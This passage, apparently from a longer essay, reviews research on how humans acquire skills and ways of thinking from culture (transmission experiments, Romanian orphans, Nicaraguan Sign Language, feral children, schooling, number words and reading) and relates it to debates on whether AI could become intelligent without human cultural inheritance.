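Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of counting contacts, because the experimenter decides who sees whose work. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Larger groups were better at keeping the net, the harder design, from deteriorating. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result for paper planes. Each participant saw the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Planes improved over the generations only when people had a single predecessor to copy, and then by about as much as when people practised alone. People with more predecessors had better planes to choose from, but the experimenters suspect that several designs were too many to keep in mind.

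A large population does not guarantee progress, but it probably helps most when a skill is hard to copy and learners can easily tell whose version works best.

### Growing into a culture

A society keeps its skills only if each new member learns them, which takes people much of their youth. In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) gathered about 23,000 records of hunting by more than 1,800 people in 40 places. The average hunter's skill peaked at 33, but it had reached 89 percent of its peak by 18 and stayed above that level until 56. The age of peak skill ranged from 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of New Guinea to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia.

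Anthropologists have often seen a late peak in hunting skill as a sign that foraging takes decades to learn. These figures support that view only weakly, since the average hunter's skill rises by only about an eighth between 18 and 33. Most of the improvement comes in childhood and adolescence, when hunters are also growing. Physical strength levels off at around the same age as hunting skill, so even the later gains may owe little to knowledge. Hunting records alone therefore cannot show how long the learning would take if the learner's body did not also have to grow. They also cover only one skill, and about three-fifths of them come from one people, the Aché of Paraguay.

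The brain also uses its largest share of the body's energy in childhood. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain takes up from birth to adulthood. At its childhood peak, the rate equals 66 percent of the body's resting energy use, or 43 percent of all the energy a child needs in a day. For a five-year-old, that is roughly 30 watts. The 20 watts used in the argument from the brain is therefore a little low for the years when people learn most, but correcting it by less than a factor of two hardly affects the argument.

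Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains need the most glucose. In Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Kuzawa argues that as humans evolved, childhood learning came to require more energy, which slowed growth and delayed maturity, giving children more time to learn. The timing fits this explanation, but the scans cannot show how much of the energy goes to learning from other people and how much to building a large brain.

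Henrich's stranded explorers include Robert Burke and William Wills, who had grown up elsewhere. In 1861 they ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but apparently didn't prepare it properly, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because Burke and Wills were also exhausted and ill, and people rarely collect stories about newcomers who managed well enough.

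### Better wheels without better theories

In 2019 Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding it. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Its speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle, because closer weights make it easier to spin, and on how they are balanced, because the right imbalance gives it a better start. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, then passed on the last two settings and their results to the next student in the chain.

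On their last try, the first students in the chains had wheels that took about 29 seconds, while the fifth students' wheels took about 25. The best possible time was about 23 seconds. The students then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5, so their understanding had not improved with the wheels.

In another 14 chains, each student could also write down a theory for the next one. The wheels improved no faster than when students inherited only two examples with their scores. Most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors, and they narrowed what the next student tried. Students who inherited a theory about keeping weights near the axle understood that factor better, but understood the effect of an unbalanced wheel less well. This is weak evidence against the idea that an AI could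 absorb human skill mainly from written explanations.

The students did not choose settings at random, however. Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the experiment, told Scientific American (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*) that the students had avoided pointless settings, and that an imperfect understanding of causes is still an understanding. Also, no students worked alone with 25 tries each, so the experiment cannot show that passing the wheel on works better than giving one person more time, and the paper planes are a reason to doubt that it does.

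The psychologist François Osiurak, writing with Reynaud in *The elephant in the room*, argues that explanations of technological progress focus on teaching and imitation and leave out technical reasoning, an individual's ability to work out how objects will act on one another. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, then repeated part of the wheel experiment and found that, unlike in the original, people's understanding of the wheels improved over the generations as the wheels did.

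In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues gave participants only partial or degraded information about earlier work, which made copying harder. Performance still improved, and the solutions became more alike. Blind copying of poor information should have made the solutions less alike, so participants were probably filling the gaps by reasoning. But in both experiments, people may have gained understanding from seeing better designs, so understanding may not have caused the improvement.

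### Reasoning first or culture first

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave individual reasoning the main role in a 2010 paper on what he calls the cognitive niche. An animal species needs many generations to evolve a way to overcome a plant's poison or a prey animal's speed. People can think of a trap or a way of cooking within one lifetime, and their prey cannot evolve a defence in time. Language lets people share such ideas easily, and cooperation makes sharing worthwhile, so Pinker expects reasoning, language and social life to have evolved together. On this view, culture mostly stores and spreads what individuals have worked out. Boyd and Henrich think that individuals work out rather little, and that most designs come from selective copying.

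If Pinker is right, a machine with a brain-like learning algorithm could work out much of what it hadn't been taught. Boyd and Henrich's view implies that it would depend more on its cultural inheritance, and that a single copy would add to that inheritance slowly.

Much of the evidence fits either view. Pinker can accept that French students improved a wheel without fully understanding it, since their intuitions still guided what they tried, and Boyd and Henrich can accept that understanding sometimes grows along with the technology. If a shrinking population lost a useful skill, that would be stronger evidence against Pinker, because people who reason as he describes should be able to work it out again. So it matters whether the Tasmanians lost anything harder to make than a bone point.

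In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the last 3.3 million years. The tools became clearly more complex than anything people would be likely to invent without a long tradition only after about 600,000 years ago. By then, human ancestors' brains had more than doubled in size. Accumulated stone technology therefore probably did not cause most of that growth, which somewhat supports Pinker's view. The evidence is not conclusive, because techniques for working wood or preparing food leave few traces.

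Researchers can test this more directly by questioning people who still make traditional tools. Pinker's view suggests that someone who makes good bows should know why they are good, whereas on Boyd's view the maker may only need to know which bows to copy. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza bow makers in Tanzania how changes in design affect a bow. The makers understood only some of the mechanics, so they could improve some features on purpose but had to rely on tradition or trial and error for others.

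## Children deprived of care, language or teaching

The students who improved the wheels and the Hadza who make bows all had an upbringing before anyone tested them, so children who missed part of theirs are better evidence about what an upbringing contributes. Researchers may not deprive children on purpose, but governments and parents have done so many times. In Romania, deprivation was so common that researchers could compare whole groups of deprived children, and in one project they chose at random which children would move to a family.

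### Foster care by lottery

Romania kept tens of thousands of children in institutions under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and for years after his fall in 1989. A few staff looked after many children, who ate, slept and used the toilet on a fixed timetable and had little conversation or play. At a Romanian minister's invitation, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project screened 187 institutionalised children under 31 months old, excluded 51 for medical reasons, and split the other 136 into two equal groups at random by drawing from a hat. One group, aged just under two on average, moved to foster families whom the project recruited and paid. The other group stayed in the usual care, because Bucharest had almost no other foster homes. For comparison, the researchers tested 72 children who had always lived with their parents.

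| Age at testing | Usual care | Foster care | Always with their parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| 54 months | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| 18 years | 65 | 73 | 95 |

These are average scores on tests of development or IQ, where 100 is typical for a person's age. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports the last round of tests, carried out almost 14 years after the project had handed its foster homes over to the local authorities. The foster group was still about nine points ahead, which is unusual because the gains from early help often fade. The researchers gave the 18-year-olds a test designed for children, since some would have scored too low on an adult one, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than the exact scores.

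Because the groups differed only by chance at the start, the move to a family very probably caused the gain. The nine points may underestimate the effect, because many children in the comparison group also left institutions. By 54 months, only 20 of the 68 children randomly assigned to usual care still lived in one, but the researchers counted every child in the group they were first assigned to.

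The larger gap, between the foster children and those who had always lived with their parents, is harder to interpret because babies weren't randomly assigned to institutions. Those who entered them had weighed about half a kilogram less at birth, and the researchers knew little about their mothers' pregnancies. The trial therefore measures how much children gain by leaving an institution at around age two, but it doesn't establish how much living there had already harmed them.

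It is also hard to tell which part of family life made the difference. In Humphreys and colleagues' analysis, the quality of care in early childhood accounted for about half of the gain in IQ, and a secure attachment to the caregiver for about 70 percent, though the two overlapped heavily. They found no such role for height, weight or head size. But the trial did not randomize how warm and attentive the foster parents were, and the researchers could not rule out better food or better schools as explanations. The clearest gain was 11 points in verbal comprehension, which depends heavily on vocabulary and general knowledge. The six-point gain in reasoning about patterns could have been due to chance. Foster parents both comfort a child and talk to her, so the trial cannot separate the effects of affection from those of information.

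*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the foster group also coped better with everyday practical and social tasks, and that the quality of care again accounted for part of the difference.

### Before and after six months

A second group of Romanian children had a much more complete change of surroundings when British families adopted them in the early 1990s. In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) followed 165 of them, along with 52 adoptees born in Britain, to the ages of 22 to 25. The Romanian institutions had been dirty, with too little food and hardly any individual attention. The children stayed there for up to 43 months, and for 12.5 months on average, according to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term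 trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*.

The children were not assigned at random, but *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains why families are unlikely to have skewed the results much by choosing the healthiest children early. The children had entered the institutions very young, and almost none left before the regime fell. How long a child stayed therefore depended largely on her age when adoption became possible.

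Children who spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees at every age. Those who spent longer had much more trouble with attention, autism-like symptoms and being too friendly to strangers, and these problems lasted into adulthood. As young adults, 36 percent of this longer-stay group were unemployed, compared with 14 percent of the British adoptees. A fifth of the longer-stay group had no serious problem at any age.

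By contrast, the proportion of them with an IQ below 80 was normal by their early twenties, though at six and eleven it had been far higher than among the British adoptees. The length of the stay also came to matter less among children who had stayed more than six months. In *The Effects of Severe Psychosocial Deprivation and Foster Care Intervention*, Fox, Almas and colleagues (2011) point out that children adopted between six and 24 months were at first ahead of those adopted later, but had lost this lead by age 11.

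The recovery may be less complete than it looks. A quarter of the adoptees had dropped out by then, and the adult test had only two parts. A group's average can also be lower even when its share of very low scores is normal. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* cites brain scans of the adult adoptees that showed abnormalities, which partly explained their lower IQ. Hunger is probably not the whole cause, because a 2008 analysis of the same adoptees found that long stays were associated with lower IQ even among children who had not been underweight.

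The adoptees recovered better than the Bucharest foster children, perhaps because they had permanent homes with fairly prosperous families. In Bucharest, the children who stayed in one foster home did best, though a child with a low IQ may also be harder to keep in one placement.

Even when their care was at its worst, all these children had some cultural inheritance, since staff spoke Romanian around them, dressed them and fed them with spoons. They mainly lacked someone who paid attention to them. Deaf children often have that attention but lack a language.

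### A language made by schoolchildren

Most deaf children have hearing parents. If the parents do not sign and the child gets little from lip-reading, she may be loved and well fed but grow up without a language she can perceive. Susan Goldin-Meadow and others have found that such children invent gestures for objects and actions and combine them in a fairly regular order. These home signs have some of the structure of language, but far less than a sign language, and they seldom develop much further within one family.

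In Nicaragua, deaf children's gestures developed further because the children met. Few deaf Nicaraguans had known one another before a special school opened in Managua in 1977. A few years later, that school and a vocational school had several hundred deaf pupils. Teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but the pupils began to share their gestures in the playground and on the bus. Each year, new children learned from the older ones, and the result is now known as Nicaraguan Sign Language.

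Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek tested how the language had changed by asking deaf signers to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured as they spoke showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement that imitated the event. The first pupils to arrive usually did the same, and used separate signs for "roll" and "down" about a quarter of the time. Those who arrived as children from the mid-1980s on used separate signs about three-quarters of the time. Separate signs are more useful because a signer can combine "roll" with "up" or "down" with "walk" to describe something she has never seen. Nobody taught the later arrivals to separate the signs, and the older pupils they learned from mostly used the single movement.

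Byrnes uses Nicaragua to argue that children who have no grammatical language around them will create one. He was answering a critic who thought an algorithm might need centuries or millennia to invent language. Nicaragua supports him on grammar, since the children needed only a decade or two. But a child with only home signs has the same kind of brain and does not get nearly as far. The Nicaraguan pupils needed one another, and the later ones needed an earlier group whose signs they could reorganise. They also lived among things that other people had invented, including the school.

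As adults, the first group of signers also understood false beliefs less well than later signers did. Jennie Pyers and Senghas (2009) showed both groups a series of pictures in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, and asked them to choose the picture that finished the story. To choose correctly, they had to see that the owner would look in the old place because he believed the object was still there. Hearing children usually manage this at four or five. Most of the first group failed, though they were in their twenties and had jobs and friends, while most of the younger signers passed. The first group also had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Two years later, some of them had learned more of these signs and had also become better at understanding false beliefs.

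Pyers and Senghas tested fewer than twenty people, and someone who fails a picture test may still cope in daily life with neighbours who hold mistaken beliefs. But the improvement is strong evidence that the first group had the necessary brains all along. They apparently improved because they gained a better vocabulary, after more than twenty years of ordinary social life had not been enough. In a later experiment, the same group did worse than younger signers at finding a hidden object after being spun around, which is easier with consistent signs for left and right. Deaf Nicaraguans who know no sign language have similar difficulty with exact numbers.

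So a generation of children can manage without an inherited grammar if they have one another, but they miss some of what an old language offers. These children learned signs for thinking and knowing only later, from other signers.

The age at which children first learn a language also matters. In 2002 Rachel Mayberry and colleagues compared deaf adults who had all started learning American Sign Language (ASL) at school, at about the same ages. Those who had heard and spoken English before losing their hearing signed well. Those who had been deaf from birth, with hardly any early language, were much worse at ASL grammar even after many years of signing. Learning a first language therefore seems to prepare the brain for later ones, even when the first is spoken and the later one is signed.

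### Taught through touch

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand, and in 1904 Keller graduated from Radcliffe College. Her early months of sight and hearing may have helped her, but Marie Heurtin, a French girl born deaf and blind in 1885, also learned language. Doctors took her for mentally deficient, and at ten she still had no language. A nun then taught her signs by touch, starting with the sign for a small knife Marie loved, and within a few years she could read Braille and hold conversations.

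Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that sight supplies over 99 percent of the sensory data that reach the brain, and sight and hearing together over 99.5 percent. If he is right, Heurtin, being deafblind, learned from less than 0.5 percent of the usual amount. Byrnes adds that deafblind people are about as intelligent as anyone else, and concludes that abundant sensory data cannot be the main explanation of human intelligence.

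The percentages probably exaggerate the point, because most of what the eyes take in is repetitive. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives a lot of data and learns almost nothing. The famous cases are also the successful ones, and many deafblind children never learn a full language. The illnesses and genetic conditions that cause deafblindness often damage the brain as well. But one clear success is enough to show that a human brain can become capable on very little data.

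Deafblind learners are good evidence that the brain can learn from little data, but they don't show that it can do so without culture. Heurtin had touch, taste and smell for ten years before her teacher arrived, but she learned no language from them. Most of what she learned afterwards came through her hands from people who already knew it. A few words spelled into a child's palm contain very little data, yet the child can learn from them that everything has a name. Deafblind learners are therefore equally good evidence that the content of the data matters.

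### Victor, Genie and Isabelle

The children most severely deprived of care, language and teaching are the best known, but their cases are the least informative. Victor came out of the woods near Saint-Sernin in southern France in 1800, aged about 12, naked and without speech. The physician Jean Itard worked with him for five years in Paris. Victor learned to dress himself, lay the table, recognise some written words and ask for milk with cut-out letters, but he never learned to talk. Philippe Pinel, the leading psychiatrist of the time, believed that Victor had been mentally disabled from birth, and some modern psychologists suspect he was autistic. His parents may have abandoned him because of a disability, in which case his years in the woods may not be the reason he never learned to talk.

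In 1970 social workers in California found a 13-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her in a bedroom since she was a toddler. He tied her to a potty chair by day, beat her when she made a noise, and allowed nobody to talk to her. She weighed about 27 kilograms when she was found. The linguist Susan Curtiss studied her for several years. In that time Genie learned many words and did well on some puzzles about shapes and space, but her grammar stayed very poor, with sentences such as "Applesauce buy store".

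Genie's case is often cited as proof that children must learn language by a certain age. But she also suffered hunger, beatings and terror, which can harm a child's mind even when the child hears language. A doctor had suspected a mental disability when she was a baby, and nobody can now establish whether he was right. Some researchers took her unusual brain activity during sleep as a sign that he was, but Curtiss disagreed because Genie's mental age rose by about a year for every year after her rescue, which is unusual in severe mental disability.

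Unlike Genie, a girl called Isabelle caught up with other children her age. In the 1930s, her American family hid her in a dark room with her mother, who was deaf and could not speak. When the authorities found her at six and a half, she communicated only by gestures, and testers put her mental age at under two. According to the sociologist Kingsley Davis, she then went through the usual stages of learning in about two years instead of six, and reached a normal level by eight and a half. She may have caught up because she was half Genie's age when she got out, or because she had always had her mother's company.

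### What Chollet inferred from feral children

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet cited feral children in an essay arguing against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI would rapidly make itself far more intelligent than people. He wrote that children who grow up outside human culture "don't develop any human intelligence", and that those raised in the wild can no longer learn human behaviour or language. He took this as a sign that human intelligence lies largely in civilisation, and that an AI could not become intelligent as a brain in a jar.

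Chollet's description of the children goes too far. Victor learned to spell a request, Genie learned words, and Isabelle went to school. Chollet admitted that the evidence was relatively scarce. But his main point does not depend on the exaggeration, since no child is known to have become a capable adult without help from other people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He compares children's need for company with the visual cortex's need for light. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes take in, does not develop properly without light, but the light does not contain the instructions for building it. Light was always present during evolution, so genes could safely come to depend on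 it. Yudkowsky thinks that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, people would have evolved a visual cortex that developed without light, perhaps because the retina would send the brain made-up shapes to practise on. In the same way, children have always had other people around them, so their brains may have come to rely on company for the basic control of thought. He argues that this need does not show how much information company supplies, or that genes could not have held the same information.

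The biology supports most of this. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) describes experiments in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived young cats and monkeys of sight in one eye. The other eye took over part of the brain area that the deprived eye would have used, and after a certain age this was hard to reverse. Many mammals even have something close to Yudkowsky's made-up shapes, in the form of waves of activity that cross the retina before the eyes open and help organise its connections to the brain.

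One of Yudkowsky's supporting claims is weaker. He says that if the visual cortex were a blank slate, it should easily learn to work with the eyes of an octopus, and he infers that it contains a lot of inherited machinery for vision. No one has tested this with octopus eyes, but around 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that area came to process vision fairly well. This result fits Byrnes's picture of a uniform cortex better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't depend on the octopus claim, though, because an input can be necessary but carry little information whether or not the machinery that uses it is specialised.

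### Triggers and contents

In his reply, Yudkowsky treats human company, like light, as an input to experience-expectant development, which usually needs its input early but can use almost any normal version of it. In the 1980s the psychologist William Greenough contrasted this with experience-dependent development, in which the brain stores something that varies between individuals, such as the way home or the words of Romanian. The brain can usually learn these things later, but it needs the specific information.

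Deprivation affects the two kinds of development differently, so studies of deprived children can test Yudkowsky's reply. The evidence from the Romanian adoptees mostly supports it. A baby of six months has learned almost nothing of her culture, and a child who enters a good home at 12 months can easily make up any lessons she missed. Yet children who had spent that long in institutions had lasting problems far more often than children with shorter stays. Missing knowledge can hardly explain this difference, but it can be explained by missing care at an age when brain development depends on it, or by physical harm done by the institution. The recovery in IQ suggests that the timing of care was not strict for general intelligence, at least.

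Mayberry's studies of late learners show that children need a first language early, as we would expect if brain development relies on that input. Deaf children in Nicaragua produced much of the grammar of their sign language without having received it from others, so at least that part of what children normally get from other people must come largely from their own minds.

But a missed trigger in childhood doesn't seem to explain everything that people fail to learn from one another. The first signers in Managua began to understand false beliefs in their twenties, when they learned signs for thoughts. If they had missed a childhood trigger, it should have been too late by then. They seem to have lacked a way of thinking that they could still learn from other people.

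The comparison with sight is also limited because light is the same for every generation and nobody had to invent it. A child's elders provide company, which has probably always affected children in much the same way, but they also provide number words and names for mental states, which earlier people had to work out. MIRI's reply shows that cases of feral children can't be used to measure how much these words contribute, but it doesn't show that they contribute little.

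Yudkowsky adds that engineers can do things evolution never did, such as building with steel and wheels. This is a good answer to the argument that the brain needs company to trigger its development. A designer who knew which trigger the brain's circuits need could supply a substitute, or build the circuits already connected. But neither method would produce the signs for thinking and knowing, or a number system. An AI would have to get those from people or invent them again.

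## What schooling, counting and reading add

Schooling offers a better test of whether culture supplies ways of thinking as well as facts, because even children who have good care at home differ in how much schooling they get. Governments have often changed how long children must attend school, and researchers can use these changes to measure what an extra year adds.

### One more year at school

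People who spend longer at school do better on intelligence tests. But children with high scores also tend to stay at school longer, so this alone does not show that school raises scores. Researchers therefore try to separate the effect of schooling from the ability a child already had. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people and found that an extra year of education raised scores by roughly one to five IQ points.

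Some of these estimates come from changes in the law. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and some districts made the change years before others. Brinch and Galloway compared the military entrance test scores of more than 100,000 young men and estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling.

Other estimates use the birthday cutoff for school entry, which can put two children born a few weeks apart a year apart at school. In 1989 Cahan and Cohen used this cutoff to study over 12,000 Israeli children aged about 10 to 12. A year of school raised scores on all twelve of their tests, by about twice as much as a year of age did.

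University isn't compulsory, so to study its effects researchers compare adults who had similar test scores as children but then studied for different lengths of time. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) lists the average gain that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found with each method.

| What researchers compare | People | Average age at the last test | Gain per extra year |
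|---|---|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 points |
| People who left school before and after a change in the law | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 points |
| Adults with similar childhood scores and different amounts of education | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 points |

The gain in the first row is the largest, but those children were still at school, and nearly half of the estimates came from tests of reading, arithmetic and other things schools teach directly. The studies of changes in the law are better evidence of a lasting effect, because most people in them had left school decades earlier. The gain was still about two points per year of schooling, and fewer than a quarter of the estimates came from tests of school subjects.

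The figure for higher education is probably too high. A test at age 10 is only a rough measure of ability at 18, and more able 18-year-olds are more likely to go to university, so some of the advantage they already had looks like an effect of studying. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in one of the British datasets that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used, and the estimated gain fell to 0.4 points a year.

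None of these studies can show what a person would be like without any schooling. A law that keeps teenagers at school for another year affects people who can already read and count, and the first years of schooling may well have a much larger effect.

### General ability or separate skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistic called *g*, for general ability. If schooling raised *g*, scores should go up on every test, especially those most closely tied to *g*. If it taught separate skills, only some scores would go up.

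Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, compared these possibilities in 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area. Most had taken an intelligence test at school in 1947, when they were 11, and all took a set of ten tests at about 70. In the model that best fit the data, education had no effect on *g* but directly raised scores on seven of the ten tests. Education was most strongly linked to remembering a story. It made no clear difference to repeating digits backwards, which depends more on how much a person can hold in mind at once.

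This evidence for separate skills is not very strong. By several standard measures, a model in which schooling raised *g* fitted almost as well. The researchers also had only one test from childhood, and a general benefit could have faded by age 70. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* supports a broader benefit. It uses changes in the school-leaving age to argue that education makes people better at finding their way in a video game, a skill schools do not teach.

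The distinction between *g* and specific skills may matter less for AI than it does to psychologists. Reading is a specific skill, but people use it to learn nearly everything else at school. Learning to read can therefore help someone learn many subjects much faster without any change in *g*.

Whole populations have also improved on these tests, a trend called the Flynn effect after the psychologist James Flynn. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that put the gain at about three points a decade over the past century. At that rate, an average person of a hundred years ago would score about 70 today, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Since people then managed their lives, much of the gain must lie in the kind of thinking that the tests reward. Flynn's example was a question about what a dog and a rabbit have in common. Someone in 1900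 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns the mark is that both are mammals. According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, the gains were about twice as large on tests of reasoning as on tests of knowledge, and scores have recently stagnated or fallen in several countries, including Norway. In 2018 Bratsberg and Rogeberg found that both the rise and the fall in Norway also appeared between brothers, so genetic change in the population cannot be the main cause. Better schooling probably contributed to the rise, but so did better food and medicine, and nobody has convincingly separated their shares.

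### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, a few hundred people in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2004, Peter Gordon reported that they had trouble matching the number of objects in a row once there were more than two or three. Michael Frank and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment in 2008 with 14 adults. When the objects stayed in view, the Pirahã almost always laid out the same number of balloons, up to ten. When the experimenter hid the objects before they responded, they often got the larger numbers slightly wrong.

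So they understood what it means for two sets to match exactly, but could not keep the exact number in mind. Frank's group called number words a "cognitive technology" for this reason. In a later experiment, English speakers made similar mistakes when they had to repeat speech aloud and so could not count under their breath. They knew the number words, but they needed to use them during the task.

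The Munduruku, another Amazonian people, have words for the numbers up to about five, but they use most of them loosely, so the word for five may also cover seven or eight. In 2004 Pierre Pica, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues tested 55 Munduruku speakers. They could tell which of two clouds of up to 80 dots had more dots almost as well as French adults. They had much more trouble when some dots went into a can, a few came out, and they had to say how many were left. The answer was never more than two, but they often got it wrong if the can had started with more than about four dots.

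People therefore seem to have a rough sense of quantity that does not depend on number words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* also reviews evidence that human babies, monkeys, horses and fish can keep track of up to about three objects. But it reports that deaf children who were exposed to their first language late did worse even with these small numbers, so early language may help with them too.

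The Pirahã may have had little practice, since they have no money and little reason to count. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who did have a reason, because they lived among people who count and they earned and spent money. The four had never learned a sign language and communicated with home signs. They held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but above three they were often off by one or two. They also could not reliably make one set equal in number to another. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school managed these tasks, so a lack of schooling does not explain their errors.

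Four people is a small sample, and they lacked a whole language as well as number words. Even so, years of handling money among people who count did not teach them exact numbers. Counting is the clearest case in which culture supplies a way of thinking. It requires very little information, just a list of words in a fixed order and a rule for matching each word to one object, yet none of the four had worked it out. This gives some support to the claim in *Limits to Learning* that nobody would invent counting alone.

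### What reading changes in the brain

Writing is about 5,000 years old, and until the last two centuries most people could not read, so evolution has not had time to produce a part of the brain for reading. Yet practised readers of every script use nearly the same small area on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere.

Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The faster people read, the more strongly the visual word form area, a region in the left hemisphere, responded to written words. It responded even in people who had learned late. In good readers it responded a little less to faces, which suggests that reading takes over space the brain would otherwise use for something else. Readers' brains also responded more strongly to spoken sentences than those of people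 who could not read.

Reading also changes what people notice in speech. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to remove the first sound from a word. Most who could not read found this very hard, but most who had learned to read as adults could do it. A later study found the same difficulty in Chinese adults who could read characters but had never learned an alphabet. So the ability to notice the separate sounds in a word appears to come largely from learning an alphabet.

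More schooling does not always produce visible changes in the brain. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* compares brain scans of thousands of British people who turned 15 shortly before or after the law began to keep pupils at school until 16 in 1972. The scans, taken decades later, showed no difference between the two groups. This does not contradict Dehaene's results, because both groups could read and the scans measured the brain's structure rather than its activity. The finding suggests that education can raise test scores without making the brain grow.

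### Card games with unschooled children

Executive function is the psychological term for the abilities people use to control their attention and behaviour, such as keeping something in mind, resisting an impulse or switching to a new rule. Psychologists have usually assumed these abilities develop in much the same way everywhere. In a standard test, a child sorts cards by colour and then has to sort the same cards by shape. In industrial countries, nearly all three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, while nearly all five-year-olds switch to shape.

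Kroupin, Davis, Henrich and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, gave this test and several others to 283 children and teenagers from Britain, the Tsimane people of Bolivia, and the Kunene region on the border between Namibia and Angola. In Kunene, some children go to good schools and others do not go to school at all. Tsimane children go to school, but they often do not share a language with their teachers.

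| Children | Schooling | Number tested | Average age | Over the age of 10, still used the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Good | 76 | 7.7 | None |
| Kunene, at school | Good | 70 | 11.7 | 1 of 41 |
| Tsimane | Limited | 73 | 10.6 | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, not at school | None | 64 | 9.7 | 7 of 20 |

The children understood the game, since at least 90 percent of every group had sorted the cards correctly by the first rule. In another test, the children had to repeat a list of unrelated words. In Britain, 27 of the 76 children remembered more than four words, although they were the youngest group, compared with only seven of the 207 children elsewhere. The researchers suggest that remembering more than four requires a strategy, such as silently repeating the list, and that people may never develop one unless they go to school or live in a society that school has shaped.

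Adults can have the same difficulty. Kroupin and colleagues describe an older study in which Kpelle farmers in Liberia who had never been to school had to sort cards that differed in shape, colour and number. All of them found one way to sort the cards, but 35 percent did not find a second and 84 percent did not find a third, even with unlimited time and explanations.

A lack of schooling does not imply an immature brain. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger children, which British five-year-olds are not expected to do. The researchers imagine a psychologist from the Himba, one of the Kunene peoples, who tests children in Boston by giving them a herd of goats for the day and finds them hopeless. Rural African children did better than European ones on at least one familiar test of self-control. *Developing an Open Multi-Domain Assessment Battery Using Laboratory Tasks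 for Children* cites a comparison in which nearly all four-year-old Nso children in Cameroon waited for a reward, while German children varied widely.

The Kunene children were not randomly assigned to school, and families who send their children there may differ in other ways. Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, also objects that the tests measure more than schooling. He reanalysed the data and found that older children did better in every group, including the one with no schooling. Among the children at school, those who did well on the tests also tended to do well in maths and reading, in some cases even after he controlled for years of schooling.

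In their 2026 *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin and colleagues accept these correlations but think they may arise because maths lessons and card games both require the same learned skill of handling arbitrary rules. That could be true of children at school, but it does not explain why children who had never been to school also improved with age. Schooling probably speeds up the development of an ability that most children would acquire to some degree anyway, and directs it towards the kind of task that schools set.

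### Market sums and school sums

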